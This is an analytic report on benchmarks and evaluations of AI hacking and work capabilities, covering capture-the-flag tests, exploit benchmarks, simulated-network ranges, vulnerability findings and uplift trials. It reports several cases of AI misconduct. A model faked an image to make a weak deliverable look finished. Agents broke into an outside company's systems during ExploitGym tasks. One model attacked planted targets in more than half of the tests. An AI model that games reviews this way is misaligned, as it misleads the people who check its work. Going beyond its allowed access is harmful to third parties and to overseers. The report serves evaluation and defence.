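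Part of the early rise came from better test conditions. At launch, some agents had an hour per project and little relevant software. By July 2026 they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A second agent also acted as a demanding client, opening the files and sending the work back for revision. The Center for AI Safety found that this improved results, which fits METR's suspicion that agents would do better on maintainer review if they could revise their work.

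The same update shows why people still judge the projects. The researchers built an AI judge and adjusted it until its overall pass rate for four older models matched that of human evaluators. It then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, where people had accepted 6.3%, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, where people had accepted 8.3%. It ranked the models correctly but made the newest ones look two to three times as successful as they were. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom, although its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge would notice this only by inspecting the 3D model in the right program.

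The index is a limited measure of real work because agents receive a complete brief and never speak to the client. Brand and Burnham therefore expect high scores to mean that professionals will delegate more tasks and spend more time planning and checking, not that AI will replace whole jobs.

### Which differences have narrowed

Benchmark results and human judgements of the same patch can differ, partly because issues leave so much out. OpenAI notes that people wrote issues and pull requests for one another, often during long discussions. An agent that sees only the issue may therefore pass every test and still annoy a maintainer by breaking an unwritten rule. In ordinary use, the agent can ask questions or a programmer can correct it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests merged fell only from 91% to 85% as AI came to write most of them, although lighter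 reviews may have helped keep the share high.

Of these studies, only the Remote Labor Index covers the models of late 2026. The newest model in the maintainer study dates from September 2025, and the company's records end in April 2026. On the Remote Labor Index, the gap between what agents produce and what clients would accept has narrowed a great deal, though the best model still fails on nearly 60% of projects. The slowdown of early 2025 has probably become a speedup. In the maintainer study, the improvement in code quality from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 is encouraging, but it doesn't establish how large that study's gap is for current models.

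The gap between growth in code written and growth in software released has widened. With autocomplete alone, commits rose by 36% and releases by 10%, a little over a quarter as much. With all three generations of tools, commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%, a sixth as much. Demirer and colleagues think future models could ease the constraint on releases by writing code that needs less review or by taking over more of the later stages. The company whose output doubled had already begun using AI to review code, but its reversal rate is only a rough indication of how well that is working.

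## Hacking tests: exercises, exploit benchmarks and simulated networks

Maintainers reject patches that work but are hard to read. Hacking tests mostly don't have this problem, because an exploit only has to work, and a program can confirm that it did by checking for a crash or a stolen password. But these tests tend to leave out much of what makes an attack difficult. A real intruder has to find a weakness that nobody has pointed out and use it before a defender steps in. The simpler tests have no defender, and their designers have already done most of the work of finding the weakness.

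### Exercises with a hidden flag

The simplest tests are capture-the-flag exercises, which students and security professionals also use for training and contests. The organisers put a string of text, the flag, in a place such as a private account on a badly built website, where players can reach it only by exploiting a weakness. Players score by submitting the flag, which is normally too long to guess, so a correct answer almost always means that the player broke in or copied someone else's answer.

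Cybench, which a team at Stanford University published in 2024, consists of 40 such exercises from four professional-level contests. The agent receives a short description, the files that human contestants got and, for some exercises, the address of a server to attack. It works in Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with hacking tools. An attempt succeeds only if the agent submits the exact flag, but the Stanford team also split the exercises into smaller questions to measure partial progress.

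Each exercise's difficulty rating is the time the fastest human team took to solve it in the original contest. These times ranged from two minutes to almost 25 hours. Without the smaller questions, the best models of 2024 solved no exercise that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes.

Every Cybench task contains a weakness that somebody meant to be found. An agent can also make as many failed attempts as its budget allows, because nobody is watching the target. Contestants often publish their solutions after a contest, so a model's training data may include the answers.

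Anthropic avoided that last problem by entering Claude in seven live contests in 2025, where the challenges were new to everyone. In PicoCTF, a contest for high-school students, Claude solved 32 of 41 challenges and came 297th out of 10,460 teams. This put it in the top 3%, or the top 5% of the 6,533 teams that solved at least one challenge. In a contest between AI systems and people, it solved 19 of 20 challenges and came 30th out of 161, even though the researcher in charge started it 32 minutes late. At the two hardest events, PlaidCTF and the qualifying round for DEF CON, it solved no challenges, but about 70% of the PlaidCTF teams also solved none.

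The clearest example of this pattern is Airbnb's invitation-only contest, where Claude solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour and was in fourth place. Over the next two days it solved only two more and fell to 39th. It was as fast as elite teams on the challenges it could do, but extra time hardly helped with the rest.

In two of the seven contests, teams defended their networks against attacks by the organisers. Claude came 10th of 28 teams and then 6th of nine, although the attackers went easier on it in the first contest and it had less equipment to protect in the second. It failed to get into one server that played an animation of an aquarium, drawn in text characters, at every login. The animation filled Claude's working memory, so it had to summarise its progress and start afresh, and it lost track of the login attempt in the process.

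Contests set different challenges each time, which makes them a poor way to track progress. AISI instead uses its own tasks, graded by how much experience a person would need to complete them. It doesn't publish the details of the riskiest tasks, which also reduces contamination. On apprentice-level tasks, which need roughly one to three years' experience, the best models succeeded just over 10% of the time in early 2024 and 50% of the time in 2025, according to AISI. In 2025 it also tested the first model that could complete at least one expert-level task, which typically needs more than ten years' experience.

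A year later, the best models were completing most of the expert tasks. gentic.news reports AISI success rates of 52.4% for GPT-5.4, 68.6% for Claude Mythos Preview and 71.4% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's lead of under three points means little. Only eight tasks in the 70-task set that AISI uses for comparisons over time are at expert level, so each accounts for 12.5 points of the expert success rate on that set.

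### From a known flaw to a working exploit

Exploit benchmarks use real software instead of puzzles. CyberGym, from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, contains 1,507 known flaws in 188 open-source projects. The agent receives a description of a flaw and the code from before it was repaired, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw. The input must crash the old version but not the repaired one. This method reverses SWE-bench's fail-to-pass test and can use the same supply of past repairs.

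Making a program crash is well short of breaking into a system. ExploitBench tests the next stage, which NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes as developing a complete exploit from a given vulnerability. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% on the benchmark, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 100% in September 2026.

OpenAI suspected contamination, since people often publish analyses of a flaw after its repair. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company built a new set from 20 serious flaws made public more recently, between June and August. All are in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the programs in web pages. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 39.0% on the new set.

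The fall from 100% to 39% is much larger than the 6 to 14 points that models lost when researchers disguised the SWE-bench projects. Memory could explain much of the drop, but the new flaws may also be harder to exploit. There are only 20 of them, so if Astra can exploit 8, its success rate on similar flaws could be anywhere from about 19% to 64%. Even the top of that range is far below 100%, so the original score is a poor guide to how well Astra would exploit a flaw that became public last month.

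The comparison between models is more reliable. OpenAI found that Astra also took control of the program much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol on the new set, and with far fewer tokens. Neither model had seen these flaws, which suggests that Astra's lead on the original benchmark did not come only from memorised answers.

During these tests, Astra also found and used two zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maintainers did not know about. It can't have memorised exploits for them, so this is strong evidence of skill. The zero-days also complicate the scoring, because an agent that gets in through a different flaw hasn't shown that it could exploit the one in the task. OpenAI ran the tests with the wider access that it gives to approved defenders, so the results overstate what an ordinary customer could get from the model.

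On ExploitGym, another test of exploit development, Astra scored 42.4%, according to noze. The benchmark is now better known for an incident in which agents working on its tasks broke into the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then tested whether models given the hardest ExploitGym tasks would attack tempting targets placed in the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. Cheating is a worse problem on hacking tests than on coding benchmarks, because a model good enough to score well may also be good enough to break into the system that scores it.

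In all three benchmarks, the agent is told which program is vulnerable, and the flaw is already known. They don't test finding a target, getting into a network or moving through it.

### Simulated networks

A cyber range is a simulated network in which an agent must carry out a whole attack. AISI's first widely reported range, The Last Ones, has about 20 computers in four connected parts. The agent starts with a foothold and must steal data from a protected internal database. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. Testers group the steps into nine milestones to measure partial progress (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026).

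In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI reported that it completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. GPT-5.5 matched that result. The later version of Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10.

Long chains of steps make small improvements at each step look dramatic. Suppose every step has the same chance of success, p, and one failure ends the attempt. The chance of finishing all 32 steps is then p³². A model that finishes 30% of the time needs p = 96.3%, and one that finishes 60% of the time needs p = 98.4%. Cutting the failure rate per step from 3.7% to 1.6% is therefore enough to double the number of completed attacks. Real steps aren't equally hard, though. If they were, a model that finishes 30% of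 the time would complete about 18 steps on average. Mythos Preview completed 22, which suggests that the later steps were harder.

AISI had planted the route through The Last Ones, which was only weakly defended. It planted nothing in Zero Energy, its hardest range, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to test whether a model could find its own attack path in a network that experts had tried to secure.

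*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a network with separate corporate, management and research sections. Its protections include signed or encrypted internal traffic, security software on the computers and a dedicated workstation for administrators. The agent starts on a Kali Linux machine that can reach the network but has no login details for it. It succeeds if it recovers the scrambled form of the main administrator's password for the research section, which amounts to control of the Windows computers there. AISI gave the agents this objective and no hints.

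AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, and an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Headlines focused on the fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the five months of human work to which some compared this run were spent building the network, not attacking it.

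Besides applying known techniques, the two Astra models formed hypotheses about how the protected services worked, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

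### What 3 of 10 and 12 of 12 imply

Ten or twelve attempts leave a model's success rate very uncertain. If the true rate is p, the chance of 12 successes in a row is p¹². A model with a true rate of 90% would succeed 12 times out of 12 in 28% of such tests, so a perfect score doesn't rule out a rate of 90%. The chance falls to 2.5% when p is 73.5%, which is the lower end of the usual 95% interval. The same method gives a 95% interval of 7% to 65% for 3 successes in 10.

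| Model and range | Successes | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (first version), The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5, The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview (later version), The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Mythos Preview (later version), Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

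The difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview could easily be luck. If both had the same true success rate and nine of the 20 attempts succeeded, a gap of three or more successes would occur 37% of the time. The evidence that the later version is better comes mostly from Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before.

If an attacker can retry unnoticed, the exact success rate matters less than whether it is above zero. At 30% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 83%. Retrying this way works only if failed attempts have no consequences, as in these ranges. On a real network, the first failure might alert the defenders, and the success rate for a single attempt would then matter most.

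Each of these intervals also applies to only one network. All 12 attempts were on the same copy of Zero Energy, and a model that has found a way through it once may well find the same way again. The attempts show that GPT-6.2 Astra can reliably break this network, but they amount to only one example as evidence about well-secured networks in general.

### Is the result a floor?

AISI calls the Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling". Better scaffolds, larger budgets or a person steering the agent could improve on them. Even GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. But it also lists conditions that made the attack easier, some of which matter more than others.

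AISI switched the models' safeguards off, so the results don't measure what customers could achieve with the public version. OpenAI told The Guardian that the released version of GPT-6.2 Astra has tighter restrictions on high-risk cyber work than the version AISI tested.

The accidental foothold is more damaging to the claim that the models broke in from outside. A mistake in the router's settings let the models make their connections look internal, so they reached protected systems without first getting past the outward-facing ones. They still had no login details, but AISI accepts that they effectively started from a position of "assumed compromise".

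Two of AISI's other new ranges roughly indicate how much it helps an attacker to start inside a network. In Doing Life, the agent starts inside a small network with up-to-date antivirus software and follows a planted route of 23 steps. In Doing Life Advanced, it starts outside, with only one deliberately vulnerable website to attack. Claude Mythos 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, together solved Doing Life in 5 of 20 attempts and Doing Life Advanced in 1 of 20, according to the figures in Faisal (2026), *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*. The advanced version also had patched computers and less powerful user accounts, so the starting point probably explains only part of the difference.

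The advance since April still stands despite the mistake. The Last Ones also gave agents a foothold, along with a planted route and weak defences. Zero Energy had stronger defences and no planted route, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed there. AISI plans to separate the two skills in the next version, with one starting point outside the network and one inside.

The lack of defenders is the biggest gap. Zero Energy had automatic security software but no people or AI systems responding to alerts. The median attack took more than 15 hours, which would have given defenders plenty of time to respond. The best evidence on this point comes from *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills. Astra scored 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evading detection, the skill Zero Energy tests least, it scored 52%, compared with 51%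 for Sol.

Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This may be compatible with AISI's result, because "hardened" covers many degrees of protection. AISI had to turn off a set of Windows protections, including one that guards stored login details, because they did not work well in the simulation. The computers also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A company with those updates and protections would have been harder to attack than Zero Energy, at least in those respects.

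The effect of the network's size is harder to judge. Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud services, no real users and none of the forgotten old equipment that companies accumulate. An attacker has less to search through but fewer mistakes to exploit, so many real networks are probably easier to enter than Zero Energy but harder to navigate.

AISI's view is convincing for the ability it measured, finding a route through a reasonably well-secured network from a position inside it. A model that does this 12 times out of 12 with a single instruction could probably do more with expert help. But the result doesn't set a minimum success rate against a company whose staff are watching, because the test doesn't show how often they would catch the agent.

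### How far open-weight models trail

Safeguards offer little protection once an equally capable open-weight model is available. AISI therefore estimates how far open-weight models are behind closed ones. It matches each open-weight model with an earlier closed model that performed about as well, and counts the months between their releases.

In July 2026, AISI put the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Both ends of that estimate come mainly from GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June. On AISI's short hacking tasks, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On The Last Ones, a simulated network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI gives more weight to the short tasks because it has many more of them than simulated networks.

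DeepSeek's V4-Pro was about five months behind on the short tasks. On The Last Ones, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not among the strongest hacking models even then. V4-Pro was therefore more than seven months behind on long attacks. Open-weight models seem to catch up on individual skills sooner than on combining them. AISI could not tell whether the models stalled because a particular step was too hard or they were bad at sustaining a long plan.

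A 100-million-token attempt at a range cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts can make up for some lack of skill, but only if the model sometimes succeeds, and V4-Pro stopped well short of the end of the range.

When AISI and its American counterpart CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July, it scored 32.2% overall, while the top US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). When scores are rising quickly, a model that is only a few months behind can score 44 points lower.

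Moonshot released a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October and published its parameters in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares it with Anthropic's model from June and concludes that the gap has "broadly held". Kimi solved Doing Life in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10. Kimi solved Doing Life Advanced in 1 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in none, though their average progress was similar. Both failed all 12 attempts at Zero Energy.

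Faisal puts the lag at about four and a half months, from Mythos 5 to Kimi's October release. It is roughly a month longer if counted to November, when the parameters were published and anyone could run the model privately. With so few attempts, AISI can't rule out modest differences between the two models, and their shared failure on Zero Energy shows only that both are below that level. A model with a true success rate of 20% would fail 12 times in a row about 7% of the time.

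Kimi refused none of the tasks, so AISI had no safeguards to remove. Each of Kimi's successful runs cost about $42. A model that anyone can download can therefore already take over a network with antivirus software and other basic protections, at least occasionally. Only the two Astra models have so far taken over Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, so a lag of four to seven months would put an open-weight model of similar ability between January and April 2027. AISI gives no month but expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models during 2027.

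## Expert red-teaming and the question of assistance

In expert red-teaming, security specialists have a model search real software for flaws, or search alongside it. They then judge whether each apparent flaw is real, whether anyone already knew about it and how much damage an attacker could do with it. In an exercise or simulated network, by contrast, the designers decide in advance what counts as success.

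Expert red-teaming avoids contamination and benchmarks that have become too easy. But nobody knows how many flaws a program contains, so the specialists can count the flaws a model finds but not the ones it misses. The specialists also choose the targets and decide which results to publish.

### How Anthropic searched for flaws

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tested the model before announcing it in April. The testers put a program and its source code on a machine cut off from the internet and gave the model a short prompt asking it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, ran the program to check suspected flaws and wrote a report. Many copies worked at once, each on a different file, starting with the files the model rated most likely to contain flaws. Another copy then discarded trivial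 findings. Human specialists checked the most serious reports before Anthropic sent them to the software's maintainers.

The team looked mainly for memory errors, such as an over-long name spilling into neighbouring memory, partly because a standard tool can confirm them almost perfectly. Anthropic had earlier sent Firefox's developers 112 flaws found by Claude Opus 4.6, and all of them were real. Logic errors, such as a login page that lets the wrong person in, are harder to confirm because someone has to decide what the program should have done. The low rate of false alarms for memory errors may therefore not apply to other flaws.

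The search of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, took a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000. It produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash machines remotely. The run that found it cost less than $50, but the cost of the whole search is the fairer figure because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

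### Help, uplift and autonomy

Help, uplift and autonomy each need different evidence, though people often treat them as one claim. A model that explains an error message to a beginner attacking an old server has helped, even if the beginner never gets in. Uplift can only be shown by a comparison with beginners who lack the model. A record of one successful run is enough to show autonomy.

An autonomous agent can in principle let a beginner do whatever the agent can do, provided the beginner can install it and get past its safeguards. It may only save time for an expert who could already do the job.

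### Anthropic's findings from 2024 to 2026

Anthropic wrote in October 2024 that models could "assist" with many tasks, which means only that they helped. In the same statement, Anthropic said it had warned about a year earlier that models might pose real cyber risks within two to three years, and that those risks were now substantially closer.

In March 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude had improved from high-school to undergraduate level in hacking exercises within a year. On Cybench, its newest model solved about a third of the exercises within five attempts, compared with about 5% for its best model a year earlier. Anthropic still judged that its models were below the thresholds at which they would substantially raise national security risks. This is compatible with the 2024 statement, because a model can help with many small tasks without making anyone a dangerous attacker.

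In the April 2026 assessment, Carlini and colleagues made much stronger claims. They reported that Mythos Preview could find zero-days in every major operating system and web browser and write exploits for them. It found almost all of the flaws without human involvement after the first prompt. The clearest comparison with an older model used Firefox flaws that Opus 4.6 had found and developers had since repaired. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times when the team repeated the experiment. Both models were tested on the same flaws, so an easier target can't explain the gap.

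These results are evidence of autonomy, but the assessment's evidence of uplift is an anecdote. Engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete exploit the next morning. Carlini and colleagues don't say how many engineers tried this or how often it failed. Engineers at an AI company are also better prepared than most beginners to set up such a run.

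People contributed to some of the most serious results. Mythos Preview found and combined flaws in several browsers by itself, but the researchers then worked with it to make the attacks more damaging. The assessment also reports that, after several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, the model had no working attack that could be launched from another computer. It did find several ways for an ordinary user to take full control of a machine.

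### Confirmed, reported and patched

By April, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws that Anthropic had found. Anthropic said it had thousands more of high or critical severity but withheld the details so that attackers couldn't use them. It had contractors review 198 reports to support the ratings, and the contractors chose exactly the same severity as Claude in 89% of cases.

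A larger check in May was less favourable. According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's progress report on its programme giving selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview, the model had rated 6,202 flaws in open-source projects as high or critical. Reviewers, almost all from six outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 of these and judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real but only 1,094 (62.4%) to be high or critical. They therefore downgraded almost a third of the real flaws, so the 198 reports were probably not typical. If 62.4% of all 6,202 flaws were high or critical, the total would be nearly 3,900, and Anthropic's claim of "thousands" would still be correct.

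Maintainers, who know how people use their software, may be stricter still. *Glasswing* (2026), from the German AI site KIberblick, cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings as high or critical and maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

Anthropic has published running totals since May. The security site Openwall (2026) recorded most of the early figures in the table, and the later ones come from Anthropic's (2026) dashboard.

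| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects concerned | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

Patches are the best evidence that the flaws are real, because maintainers have little reason to change their code for a flaw that doesn't exist. Anthropic also considers them a more reliable measure than its "true positive rate", the share of reviewed findings that the outside firms confirm. That rate was 94.2% in November, but the firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 findings. Anthropic prioritises findings that look most serious, so the rate may not hold for the rest. The rate also counts flaws that someone else had already reported and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix.

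The low number of patches made some security experts suspicious. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found "something fishy about the data" and called Anthropic's refusal to release details a big problem. In its May report, Anthropic had given three reasons for the low number: maintainers were still early in the usual 90-day period for repairs, some patches had probably gone uncounted, and many maintainers were overloaded. Several maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

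The 90-day period now explains less of the gap between reported and patched flaws. Even if all 629 patches had fixed flaws reported by May, they would cover only about 40% of those 1,596 flaws. Between May and November, reported flaws grew by about 3,500 and patches by about 530. Overloaded maintainers are therefore the more convincing explanation, although some reports may also have been duplicates or too minor to fix quickly.

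VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is harsher, calling the programme "a staggering failure". VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, traced to Anthropic 442 entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, about 0.5% of the year's total. It knew of attackers using only two of them, and it counted just 217 fixes.

Some of this criticism comes from misreading Anthropic's figures. KIberblick points out that the 217 findings are only those marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, while maintainers had patched 629. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), a "duplicate" is a finding that turned out to be the same flaw as another of Anthropic's own findings, but VulnCheck took the growing number of duplicates as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first. Flaws are reported privately so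 that they can be repaired before attackers learn of them, so the low number of attacks doesn't show that these flaws were harmless.

Anthropic publishes a hash of each finding in the ledger, a string of characters calculated from the report. Changing the report would change the hash, so anyone can later confirm that Anthropic has not rewritten it. But readers can't tell from the hash whether an unpublished flaw is real, new or serious. The browser exploits that Anthropic described in April were also weak evidence, because readers had neither the exploits nor a record of the failed attempts.

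### What two projects found

Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. This is strong evidence that the flaws were real, because Mozilla judged and repaired them itself.

The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet, got less useful results from Anthropic's models. KIberblick reports that curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, received reports of five "confirmed" vulnerabilities from Mythos in May, but only one remained after hours of checking, and it was of low severity.

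In October, Anthropic began offering free scans to open-source projects that ask for them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) acknowledges that human checking had become a bottleneck. Curl signed up and received 45 reported vulnerabilities in one email. Anthropic rated one medium severity and the other 44 low. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs at all. The remaining report was completely wrong, and following its advice would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

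Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) described a real problem, but only 11% described a vulnerability. Outside firms can therefore confirm more than 90% of findings while maintainers feel most of the warnings were unnecessary. Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities". Curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, which lowered the share. Curl's code has also been scrutinised for decades, so it may have few serious flaws left.

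Stenberg's opinion of AI reports in general had changed by then. Curl had stopped paying for reports because of AI-generated "slop". In *curl up 2026 summary*, Stenberg (2026) describes the period since about March as "high quality chaos". Reports are now usually worth reading, which takes up more of the maintainers' time.

### OpenAI's assessment of Astra

In 2026, OpenAI had specialists assess Astra against a web browser and an operating system, both hardened with extra protection. OpenAI reports that the model found previously unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks. In the browser, opening a file was enough to give the attack control outside the area that confines web content. On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's account to full control.

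OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" partly because of this evidence. This is the highest cyber rating in OpenAI's safety framework, and no earlier OpenAI model had received it. A model can qualify by finding and exploiting zero-days of every severity in many hardened, critical systems without human intervention.

In the announcement, OpenAI didn't name either product or give the number of attempts, the cost or what the specialists did in the runs. One browser and one operating system also don't amount to "many" systems, although OpenAI may have tested others that it didn't describe. The missing details matter more because Irregular saw Astra fail against fully hardened targets. The report is good reason to take Astra's abilities seriously, but readers can check less of the evidence than they can for Mythos Preview, because maintainers have been confirming and patching the flaws it found for months.

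### Trials with people

None of these assessments measured uplift, and published trials of people with and without AI are rare in cybersecurity.

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) describes an early study that Meta ran with 62 of its employees, half of them experts in offensive security. Each participant spent an hour on one challenge with a search engine, then an hour on a different challenge with both a search engine and Meta's Llama 3 model. Because everyone used the model second, practice or tiredness could also have changed their results.

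AISI commissioned a better-controlled trial from RAND, a research organisation. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 157 people into a group with AI and a group without it. The participants ranged from novices to people with technical skills, and they attempted three complete attacks between September 2025 and January 2026. The models included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

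Most of the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. On the easiest attack, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher among novices and five points higher among technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, but this difference was not significant either.

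These results don't rule out a benefit from AI. If half of the participants were novices, each group had only about 39 of them, and chance alone could produce a difference of around 20 points. The trial could therefore easily have missed a real gain of 18 points. Safeguards may also have reduced the effect, since half of the participants with AI had requests refused.

Novices gained most from AI on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave them enough basic skill, or enough motivation, to keep going, but helped less with the later steps.

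In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, the same researchers (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) then gave the challenges to Claude Code instead of human participants. The agent, running on Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, solved each challenge in under an hour, whereas the human participants had eight hours for the harder ones. All the challenges together cost less than $20. The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and the researchers stepped in only when a program got stuck.

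Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out these attacks. This is plausible, but their test included no novices. A beginner might give up during installation, fail to recognise that a program is stuck, or abandon the attempt after a refusal. The comparison also changes both the year and the type of tool, since participants had chatbots from 2025 while the later test used agents from 2026. One model also used progress that another had left on the target, so at least one attack was easier than it would have been on a fresh system.

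Even so, the two studies show that what a model can do on its own may differ greatly from how much it helps a person. In the trial, people had to understand the model's advice and carry out each step themselves, and nearly all of them failed at the harder attacks. In the other study, the agent carried out the steps itself. A trial of people using chatbots can therefore seriously underestimate what a beginner could do with an agent.

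It is also unclear who gains most from AI assistance. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, reports on a contest in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Experienced teams gained considerably, while less skilled teams did worse, the opposite of the pattern in the RAND trial. However, teams chose whether to use AI, so those that did may have differed from the others in skill or effort. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) studied 41 people in another contest, but only three of them were experts.

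Estimates of risk depend partly on whether AI helps beginners or experts more. If beginners gain most, the number of capable attackers grows, and refusals on public chatbots may stop some of them. If experts gain most, there may be few new attackers, but existing groups can attack more targets or better-protected ones, and they are more likely than beginners to know how to get round a refusal.

Without more trials, analysts have to estimate these effects. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) presents nine models that predict how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much harm they do. Human experts, and language models simulating experts, provide the inputs by estimating what a given benchmark score would mean for each step of an attack. This method makes the assumptions visible, but the link from score to uplift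 still depends on judgement. Trials with people are also slow. RAND published its results in May 2026, four months after the last session, and by then its researchers had seen newer agents solve the same challenges.

### Did the 2024 forecast come true?

The next generation of models, those of 2025, did improve at short hacking tasks, as the time horizons measured by AISI show.

Anthropic's forecast came true late for the long, multi-step attacks it had singled out. The models of 2025 still struggled with these attacks, and the large improvement came only with Mythos Preview in April 2026, 18 months and several Claude releases after the forecast. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the model's progress on exercises as "continued" and its progress on multi-step attacks as "significant".

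Nobody can say whether the models from 2024 assisted people more than earlier ones did. The RAND trial tested the generation that Anthropic had been predicting and found no clear uplift on complete attacks, but it didn't include a model from 2024.

Anthropic's older warning has held up better. Its window of two to three years, counted from late 2023, runs from late 2025 to late 2026, and both Mythos Preview and Astra appeared in that period. According to their developers, both could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software.

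## What has been observed in real attacks and incidents

Tests measure what a model can do when somebody gives it a target. It is harder to find out what attackers do with models, because developers and victims each see only part of an attack. A developer can read the requests that a suspicious customer sends to its models, but often can't tell whether the customer used the resulting program. A victim can reconstruct an intruder's actions from its logs, but usually can't tell whether a person or a model wrote the intruder's tools. Companies that publish breach statistics combine many such investigations months later, so their statistics have the same gaps.

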